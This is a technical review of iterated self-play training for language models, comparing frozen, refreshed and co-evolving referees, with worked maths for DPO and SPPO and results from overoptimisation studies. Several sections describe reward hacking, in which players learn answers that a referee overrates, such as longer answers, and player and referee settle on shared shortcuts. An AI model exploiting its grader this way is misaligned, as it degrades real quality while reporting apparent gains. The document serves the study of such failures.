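# Frozen and co-evolving referees in iterated language-model self-play

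## How self-play with a model referee works

Iterated self-play methods train a language model on answers it wrote itself. The model writes several answers to each question in a set, a second model or the same model grades them, and the grades become training data for the next version, which then writes new answers. The *player* is the model in training; papers also call it the policy, the actor or the solver. The *referee* is any model whose grades of the player's answers are used to train the player. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare answers. A model grades far more cheaply than a person does, but everything the player learns about quality in this loop comes from the referee, so it can learn the referee's errors too.

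A referee may be a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It may also be a reward model, which outputs one number per answer, or a preference model, which takes two answers and outputs the probability that the first beats the second.

### One round of training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the player samples four answers to each training question, with enough randomness for them to differ. A judge scores each answer without access to a reference solution and accepts those that score 0.5 or more. For each question, the training program pairs an accepted answer, labelled *chosen*, with one the judge did not accept, labelled *rejected*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the updated player samples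 again. Most runs last two rounds, which papers also call iterations. A version with the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 uses 128 questions and at most 96 training steps per round.

The player writes both answers in a pair, so the referee contributes only by selecting answers. If it accepts all or none of the four answers to a question, that question yields no pair, and the player learns nothing from it.

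Other loops have the same basic structure but different components. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes one pattern in which the training program keeps only the best answers and fine-tunes the player on them. In another, the model grades its own output and learns from the grades by reinforcement learning or DPO. The overview places Self-Rewarding Language Models, Meta-Rewarding and SPPO in this second group. All these loops sample new answers as the model changes. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out that sampling from the current model lets training go beyond what the initial model would have written, which matters most late in training, when the two models differ greatly.

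### From comparisons to scores

The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To build a reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

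Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an average score of 2 under one reward model may not mean the same as an average of 2 under its retrained successor. Giving each answer a single number also puts all answers to a question in one order, so unlike a preference model, it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

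### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF trains the player to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the player's distribution over answers has moved from that of a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the player from before training. The penalty is meant to keep the player close to the kind of answer that the reward model scores accurately. The usual algorithm needs a lot of memory, since it holds four models at once by Wang and colleagues' count.

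Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result. For any reward r, the best possible player under the penalised objective gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for real text. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

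r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the Z term is the same for both, so it cancels. The resulting loss contains nothing except the player and the reference:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the *implicit reward*. It measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, scaled by β. At the first step the player and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by 1 only when the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected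 one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Spread over the several hundred tokens of the two answers, this is a change of a few per cent per token.

A DPO-trained player encodes a reward function in its weights. If it is also prompted to act as a judge, it has two referees, the reward function and the prompted judge, which may disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this disagreement.

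*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the reference model does not favour the rejected answer too strongly. The reference's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one must be less than the true score difference divided by β. With a score difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so two answers of unequal length can easily differ by more. Beyond the limit, DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, and the loss can fall while the player still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. A falling loss in a self-play round is therefore weak evidence that the player now writes the better answer.

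### How closely the referee follows the player

Designs differ in how tightly they tie the referee to the player. A frozen referee, the loosest design, keeps the same weights in every round. A refreshed referee stays fixed within a round and is replaced by a retrained or newer version before the next, much as target networks are in reinforcement learning. Other designs tie the two more tightly by training a separate referee alongside the player. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts a Judge to the latest version of its player, and *EvoLM* (2026) alternates updates between the player and a model that writes grading criteria. The tightest design is a self-judge, which shares one set of weights with the player and so changes whenever the player does, whether or not anyone intended its grading to change.

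As the player improves, a frozen referee can become unable to distinguish good answers from better ones. Early in training, it has to separate sound answers from plainly bad ones. *J-Zero* observes that this easy distinction becomes less informative because a strong player seldom writes a plainly bad answer, so progress depends increasingly on close comparisons. The player can also learn to exploit the referee. The referee was trained on a particular set of answers, and self-play pushes the player towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that were absent from that set and that the referee overrates.

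A model can train against a frozen referee without exploiting it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge-based reward on answers by four other models, froze it, and trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B against it. It checked all 25,600 answers of a run against an answer key that the reward never used. The average reward never rose above the player's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat over training. The questions had known correct answers, which is an easier setting for a frozen referee than open-ended writing.

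A moving referee avoids some of this because it can learn from the player's current answers. But its standard can also change, so an answer can score higher in round three only because the referee grades differently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that player and referee can settle on shared shortcuts when no outside data constrains them. *Co-RL* (2026) reports a measured example. In TTRL, a method that treats the majority answer among the player's own samples as correct, wrong majorities reinforced themselves and label accuracy fell during training. When two models from different families supplied each other's rewards instead, label accuracy held, and both finished about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

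### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* is training past the point where a higher referee score still means a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a player against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. To optimise the player, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

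The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial player, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, two simple formulas fitted the gold curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d (a − b log d)

The gain peaks at d = a/2b under the first formula and falls to zero at twice that distance. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) under the second and declines more slowly, falling to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

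Gao and colleagues distinguished two causes of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. Any proxy contains some, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for errors that raise it, and the gold score rises more slowly. Noise of the simple kind they analysed cannot make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the player producing outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

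Proxies that were larger or trained on more data were more resistant to over-optimization, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxy learned almost nothing. A player of 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger player over-optimizes against a given referee sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they warned that the models were too weak to manipulate a referee deliberately. For a referee retrained over k rounds, their formula predicts an extra gold gain of b·d·log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. This prediction assumes that a and b stay constant between rounds, which they did not test.

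The same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Rafailov and colleagues reported that the decline often began before the player had seen the whole data set once.

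Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more a player can gain from a frozen referee trained on more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would make the peak only 1.4 times as high. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well in several of their tests, and they selected among sampled answers without training a player, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. According to their theory, the KL divergence permitted before stopping should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

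### How researchers measure progress

A self-play loop needs a measure from outside it, if only to show *saturation*, the round after which further training no longer improves the score on that measure. Much of the self-play literature uses AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the player's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The length-controlled win rate is the player's share of wins, statistically adjusted for answer length because model judges tend to favour long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, and its first version uses 500 harder questions from real users. Both tests are outside the loop, but a language model still judges the answers. If that judge and the referee share a weakness, answers that exploit it will score higher with both.

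Exact-match tests avoid this. A program compares the player's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs the player's code against unit tests. These tests work only for tasks with a checkable result, so they are of little use for judging advice or prose.

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test the referee instead, by counting how often it picks the better answer from pairs where the better answer is known. They can show whether retraining has damaged a referee. For example, the *J-Zero* Judge's score on RM-Bench rose from 92.61 to 93.95 while it adapted to its player. The benchmarks are less reliable for predicting which referee will train the better player. In *EvoLM*, a criteria-writer that finished training before the player started scored higher on a fixed test than one trained jointly with the player. Yet the jointly trained one produced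 a slightly better player, which averaged 69.3% across tasks, compared with 68.3%.

The referee's own score is not enough to show whether the player has improved. Training against a frozen referee pushes that score up, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues it kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. If the referee is also changing, its scale may shift between rounds as well. Even a pass rate on programming problems can be misleading if the problems are in the training set. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracked a jointly trained player and reward through six rounds on 311 such problems. The training pass rate peaked at 69.6% in the last round. In that round, the first-attempt pass rate on HumanEval, a separate coding test, was 77.4%, which was below the baseline.

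## Self-play against a fixed preference model (SPPO)

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses the same small preference model as the referee in every round. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) published it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, with results from three rounds of training and a game-theoretic proof of convergence that assumes the referee never changes. Later papers often compare their methods with SPPO.

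### Alignment as a two-player game

Suppose two language models answer the same prompt and a preference model compares the answers. The first model's payoff is the probability that its answer wins, and the second model's payoff is the probability that it loses. The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game. If P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that an answer from model π beats one from model π′, the aim is to find

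π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is the model with the highest win rate against whichever opponent beats it most often. Both sides have the same options, so the best strategy for one is also the best for the other, and it wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both sides use it, neither can gain by changing, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. Papers also call this model the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. The symmetry lets a single model look for the equilibrium by playing against itself.

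The payoff comes from a preference model because a reward model cannot represent preferences that form a loop. Wu and colleagues cite 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky that found such loops in people's choices. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) add that a group's preferences can form a loop even if no member's do.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. A model that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C, and a model that always gives B or C can be beaten in the same way. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against that mixture, A wins with probability (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, and so do B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time.

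If the probability that C beats A drops to 0.6 and the other probabilities stay the same, the equilibrium becomes 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. In a three-way loop, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B's share therefore falls, although none of its own comparisons changed. The old mixture is no longer safe, since a model that always gives A now beats it 53% of the time. A reward model fitted to these preferences would score A highest, because A wins most often on average. Without a KL penalty, the player would learn to give only A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

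The equilibrium therefore depends on the referee. Changing one probability by 0.1 lowered the share of B in the player's answers by 13 percentage points. Retraining the referee between rounds would shift the equilibrium in the same way, as would an error of that size in a fixed referee.

### Why a preference model might not need retraining

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which answers it was trained on. If the data contain many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but few of C with A, a reward model will score A above B and B above C. Its scores will then imply that A beats C up to 84% of the time, even though C beats A 70% of the time in the original example. A preference model can learn each pair separately, so with enough data it will predict C's 70% win rate however rare the pair is.

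The game-theoretic case for a fixed referee is that the correct verdict on any given pair of answers stays the same, even as the player improves and writes different answers. But this argument assumes unlimited data and a model able to fit them. A real preference model has seen only a tiny fraction of possible pairs and can misjudge the rest.

### From the game to a loss function

SPPO looks for the equilibrium with multiplicative weights, a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed for games in 1999. Call the player in round t π_t, and let P(y ≻ π_t | x) be the probability that answer y to prompt x beats an answer drawn from that player. The next player should be

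π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) ) / Z(x)

where η sets the size of the step and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as the best player under RLHF's penalised objective. A win probability takes the place of the reward, and the current player takes the place of the original reference model.

In the first example, suppose the player gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. A wins 50% of its comparisons with the player's answers, B wins 45% and C wins 55%. With η = 1, one update raises C's share from 25% to 26.3%, lowers B's to 23.8% and leaves A's almost unchanged.

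A language model cannot set the probability of every possible answer directly, so SPPO turns the update into a loss. Taking logarithms gives

log( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x)

DPO gets rid of the Z term by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. SPPO keeps one equation per answer and replaces log Z(x) with the constant η/2. It then minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

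loss = [ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η ( P̂(y ≻ π_t | x) − ½ ) ]²

P̂ is the win probability estimated from a few sampled answers. An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons should keep its current probability, one that wins more should become more probable, and one that wins fewer should become less probable.

The constant η/2 is a rough approximation of log Z. Wu and colleagues show that it is correct, in the limit of many samples, if both answers in every comparison are equally likely to win. If the answers have a strict order and η is 1,000, the value in their experiments, log Z is close to η. The exact update would then lower the probability of nearly every sampled answer and raise only that of the best. They chose η/2 because they were interested in inconsistent preferences, and they suggest tuning the constant.

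To compare the loss with DPO's, take one pair with a certain winner. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η and b the loser's. The SPPO loss is then proportional to

(a − ½)² + (b + ½)² = ½ (a − b − 1)² + ½ (a + b)²

The first term on the right depends only on the gap between the two answers, a − b, as DPO's loss does. The second penalises any rise or fall the two log-ratios share. DPO has no such term, so it can widen the gap while making the winning answer less probable. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) concludes that DPO and SPPO have the same optimisation target and differ only in derivation, but that comparison considers only the gap, and SPPO's squared loss also constrains the sum.

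### What the convergence proof covers

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the players from T rounds approaches the equilibrium. They measure how close it is by the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the average player minus the average player's win rate against that opponent. This gap is zero at the equilibrium and shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes that the language model can represent every update exactly.

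The guarantee applies to the average player, but in practice researchers use the last one. The difference matters when preferences form a loop. In the three-answer example, the average converges, but each exact update moves the player itself slightly farther from one third each, because it shifts towards whichever answer beats its current favourite. The bound also contains a constant that grows as the initial model's least likely answer becomes less probable, and for long texts this constant is enormous. Three rounds are far too few for the bound to guarantee anything.

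The proof also uses the same function P in every round. If the referee changes between rounds, each update belongs to a different game, and the theorem does not apply to the average. A fixed referee avoids this problem, but the player then converges to that referee's equilibrium, which reflects any errors in the referee's preferences.

### Nash-MD and Direct Nash Optimization

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, is one of two related methods that aim at the same kind of equilibrium. The player competes against a blend of itself and its initial version. The blend's probability for an answer is proportional to the current player's probability raised to one power times the initial model's raised to another. This keeps the player near its starting point. It also lets them prove that the last player converges, so the earlier ones don't have to be stored. The equilibrium it reaches is that of a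 game with a KL penalty, and the proof covers an idealised player with a separate adjustable probability for every answer. They tested neural versions on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), or DNO, fits differences between win rates, so the Z term cancels as it does in DPO. Its practical version is close to DPO on pairs chosen by score. A strong model scores several of the player's answers and one from a stronger "teacher" model, and training uses only pairs with a large difference in score. In the largest original run, GPT-4 Turbo was both the scorer and the teacher, and a 7-billion-parameter player reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% after six rounds.

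Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt DNO with GPT-4o as both scorer and teacher. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for an older Mistral 7B. These figures are not comparable with SPPO's, because GPT-4o was also the benchmark's judge and baseline. The gains reflect the teacher as well as the fixed referee, since a version without the teacher's answers scored 6 to 10 points lower, as did versions without two other parts of the procedure. When larger open models of the same family replaced GPT-4o in both roles, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. All results are from single runs. Tsai and colleagues note that the practical procedure does not inherit DNO's theoretical guarantees.

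### Three rounds with PairRM

SPPO's referee is PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, about one eighteenth the size of the smaller player. Its design comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023), a system for combining the outputs of several language models. PairRM takes the prompt and both answers together as input. Its developers shuffled the order of the answers during training so that its preference would depend less on which came first. The design does not rule out loops, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

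Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and split them into three portions, one per round. For each prompt, the player wrote five answers and PairRM compared them with one another. The training program kept the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, and estimated each one's win probability from its comparisons with all five. The researchers also used PairRM to choose the training settings, picking those with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

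The SPPO paper emphasises that the method needs no answers or preferences from GPT-4 or another stronger model. This is true of the training loop, but PairRM itself was trained on outside data. The SPPO paper describes that data as human preference datasets, while Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, describe it as a large set from humans and GPT-4.

The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, were:

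| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11 | 22.92 |
| Round 1 | 24.79 | 31.73 |
| Round 2 | 26.89 | 35.15 |
| Round 3 | 28.53 | 38.77 |

*Meta-Rewarding* reports 38.77% for SPPO on Llama-3-8B, which matches this table, and 39.44% for its own method, which trains a self-judge. The 0.67-point difference is too small to rank the methods. *Meta-Rewarding* also reports its own evaluation of the untrained Llama model, which scored 24.57%, 1.65 points above the published score, probably because of different prompt formatting.

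The first round produced two thirds of Mistral's total gain and more than half of Llama's. Mistral improved in all three rounds, but by less each time. Its score on Arena-Hard also rose every round, from 12.6 to 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, its score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 before recovering to 7.59.

The results are less favourable on tests with answer keys. Mistral's average over six such tests rose from 65.74 to 66.75 in round two, then fell to 66.40. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also peaked in round two. Llama's six-test average rose throughout, from 68.37 to 70.29, but more than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Its GSM8K score fell a little every round, from 75.89 to 74.91. Training on PairRM's preferences evidently helped the players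 write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but did very little to improve their mathematics.

The number of useful rounds with a frozen referee depends on the loss function. Using the same prompts and referee, Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral with DPO and with IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss on the gap between two answers. DPO peaked at 24.23% in round two and fell to 22.30%, while IPO peaked at 23.78% in round one and fell to 20.06%.

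PairRM did not detect these declines. When the researchers used it to compare the finished models, it preferred each round's player to the previous round's for all three methods. It also preferred IPO's final player to SPPO's, although IPO's scored more than eight points lower on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers. Whatever the cause, IPO had learned to win PairRM's preference at the expense of quality as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

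Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that SPPO did not overoptimise against PairRM. They had the final player write 16 answers to each question and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.53% to 32.13%. If the player had exploited PairRM's errors, further selection by PairRM should have helped less, or even hurt. The same selection raised the untrained model's win rate somewhat more, by 5.34 points. The test is good evidence that PairRM could still identify better answers after three rounds, but it cannot show whether that would hold after further rounds.

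### What happens after round three

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, repeated the Mistral experiment with SPPO's default settings and continued it for nine rounds. They obtained these AlpacaEval 2 results, in per cent:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 |
| 2 | 28.38 | 27.43 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 |
| 4 | 28.45 | 30.20 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 |
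| 6 | 28.03 | 30.99 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 |
| 8 | 22.94 | 28.26 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round three, the last round of the original experiment. With only 805 questions, chance could move a score by a point or more, so rounds two to six are best read as a plateau. The fall from round seven onwards is too large to attribute to chance. Average answer length nearly doubled over the nine rounds. The player's score stayed above its starting value of 17.11% throughout.

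Tang and colleagues blame overoptimisation against PairRM. Repeated prompts may also have contributed. UltraFeedback was split into portions to prevent overfitting, but there were only three, so later rounds presumably reused prompts the player had already trained on.

Their remedy leaves the referee alone and restrains the player. SPPO measures each update from the player at the start of the round, so nothing ties the player to the model it was before round one. RSPO (Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization) adds a penalty for distance from that original model:

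RSPO loss = SPPO loss + λ R(π, μ)

where μ is the original model, R measures the distance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For suitable choices of R, they prove that the last player converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The best penalty for Mistral combined KL divergence in both directions. One direction discourages answers that the original model would rarely give, and the other discourages dropping answers that it would give often.

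With this penalty, Mistral reached 35.44% in round three, compared with 28.53% for SPPO, after trailing slightly in round one (23.16% against 24.79%). With a simpler penalty, Llama-3-8B reached 43.66% instead of 38.77%, while the smaller Gemma-2-2B gained only about a point. The comparison somewhat favours RSPO, because the researchers tuned the penalty for each model but ran SPPO at its default settings. Mistral's gain is still large, and it came with the same 0.4-billion-parameter referee.

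A larger frozen referee also helped. Tang and colleagues replaced PairRM with GPM-8B, a preference model with 8 billion parameters. Plain SPPO on Llama-3-8B then did about as well as RSPO, which restrains the player more tightly, did with PairRM.

*S-SPPO* (2026) instead changes the payoff, adjusting the preference model's win probabilities with information about the answers' meaning. It proves that the adjusted game is still constant-sum, so the average player converges to that game's equilibrium at the same 1/√T rate as in SPPO. An additional loss term, based on the model's internal representations of answers, can shift that equilibrium by a limited amount, but the referee's underlying judgements still determine where the player converges.

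When Tsai and colleagues tried to reproduce SPPO, the trained model performed worse than the model they started from. However, they had tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion from the run.

The late decline looks more like exploitation of PairRM than a sign that the player had become too good for PairRM to judge. Without a penalty, the player seems to have moved towards answers that PairRM overrated. PairRM still picked out better answers after round three, and under RSPO it guided the same Mistral model more than six points past the level at which SPPO had stalled. None of these papers tests the explanation directly by measuring PairRM's accuracy on pairs of answers from each successive round.

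## Refreshing the referee between rounds

Refreshing the referee between rounds is meant to give the player a stable standard during each round without letting the referee fall too far behind the player's answers. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning adopted a similar compromise a decade ago, when they trained networks on targets that those networks had helped produce.

### Target networks in reinforcement learning

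DQN (short for deep Q-network) is a system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward the player can expect after taking action a in state s and playing well from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′. Training then moves the estimate towards the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; w̄)

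where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and w̄ stands for the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the network in training. The training program adjusts the current weights w to reduce the squared difference (y − Q(s, a; w))².

The copy is needed because the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a network trained without a copy as "chasing its own tail". Successive states in a game often look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for a state s usually also raises the estimate for the next state, s′. If the estimate for s′ rises by 0.9 for every 1 that the estimate for s rises, and γ is 0.99, the target rises by 0.89 for every 1 that the estimate for s rises. The estimate for s then has to rise by about nine times the original gap to reach the target. If the estimate for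 s′ rises by 1.1 instead, the target rises faster than the estimate for s, and both grow without limit.

In the simplest design, the training program copies the current weights into the target network at regular intervals (w̄ ← w) and leaves them alone in between. The network then has a fixed set of targets to fit, as in ordinary supervised learning, until the next copy. The other common design updates the copy at every step, but only slightly:

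w̄ ← ρ w̄ + (1 − ρ) w

With ρ = 0.999, a typical value, each step closes a thousandth of the gap between the copy and the current network. If the current network stopped changing, half the gap would close in about 693 steps and 99% in about 4,600. If it keeps changing at a steady rate, the copy trails it by about 1,000 steps.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots and vehicles on more than 20 physics tasks. Their system had one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, and it trained reliably only with target networks, which are delayed, moving-average copies of both. Without these copies, it performed very poorly on many of the tasks. They noted that the delay could slow learning but found that the added stability more than made up for this.

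In an idealised case, we can calculate how much slow-moving targets delay learning. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) considers targets that move only a fraction α of the way to their new value at each update. This raises the share of the error that can remain after an update from γ to 1 − α + αγ. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the share rises from 0.99 to 0.999, so learning takes about ten times as many updates. In the paper's experiments, larger networks stayed stable even when the targets moved quickly, and slow targets seemed most useful for networks too small to fit the values accurately.

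A delayed copy doesn't prevent every instability. In the example with 1.1, each new copy would still start a larger chase than the one before, but in steps instead of continuously. The term r usually keeps DQN's estimates tied to the game, because it comes from the game and not from the network. Without r, estimates of zero everywhere would satisfy the formula, and the network would learn nothing about how to play.

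A self-judge has no equivalent of r. Its grades come entirely from the model, and a copy saved a round earlier is likely to make many of the same errors. Grading with the older copy can slow drift in the standard, but it can't show which version was right. A refresh can correct the referee only if it adds information from outside the model, such as human labels, an answer key or the results of the player's actions. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses results. In each of four simulated rounds, the player holds 400 conversations with another language model that stands in for the real world. The training program then refits a Q-function to the outcomes and uses it as the reward model for that round's training.

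### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether retraining a referee on new labels every round ends overoptimisation, postpones it or lets it recur in other forms. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold reward model in place of human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters, the player had 410 million and the main proxy reward models had 70 million.

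In each of the four rounds, the latest player first wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection. The gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a proxy on the labels, starting from the same base model every round. The player then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

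The set-up put the referee under heavy optimization pressure. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a player that had moved 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence). Answers were at most 256 tokens long, so 200 nats is a very large change, equivalent to making a typical token more than twice as probable.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point if the player had restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

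Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for retrained referees predicts a slowdown of roughly this shape, with gains of 0.69 units in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their results, so the agreement is only qualitative.

#### Which preference data to keep

By the fourth round there were four sets of preference data, each from a different version of the player. The researchers compared training the proxy on all the sets together, on the latest set alone, and on a sample from every set that kept the total at its original size. In all three cases, they reset the player each round.

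Pooling everything consistently gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and its lead was visible as early as the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest set. A variant of sampling that used each instruction exactly once had a small advantage between 100 and 250 nats.

Pooling probably helped mainly by providing more data. In the fourth round, the pooled proxy learned from four times as many comparisons as each of the other two. The sampled data also covered every version of the player, but without the extra quantity it helped only a little. Wolf and colleagues also started with only 1,000 comparisons, about half the number that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much at all. More labels might therefore have produced some of the four-round improvement in the first round. A comparison with one round trained on 4,000 pairs from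 the original player would settle this, but Wolf and colleagues did not run it.

Pooling needs no extra labels, but it takes more computation. Over four rounds, the pooled proxies train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, while proxies that use only the latest set train on 4,000 in total. The extra computation hardly matters for a small reward model.

The researchers also tried to carry information forward by combining the proxy reward models themselves. They averaged the scores of all the proxies so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the proxies' weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods was clearly better than using the latest proxy alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both improved considerably and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods run every past proxy during training,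 so they need more computation each round.

#### Where to start the player

After retraining the referee, researchers have to decide which player it should train. Wolf and colleagues tried three options:

- Reset the player to the supervised model from before the first round.
- Start from a blend of the previous round's starting weights and final weights.
- Continue from the previous round's final weights.

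Resetting the players was the most reliable method. Players that continued from their final weights overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The choice of data doesn't explain this failure, since the reset players improved every round with the same sampled data. The blended players improved steadily but never caught up with the reset ones, and blending could not correct the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

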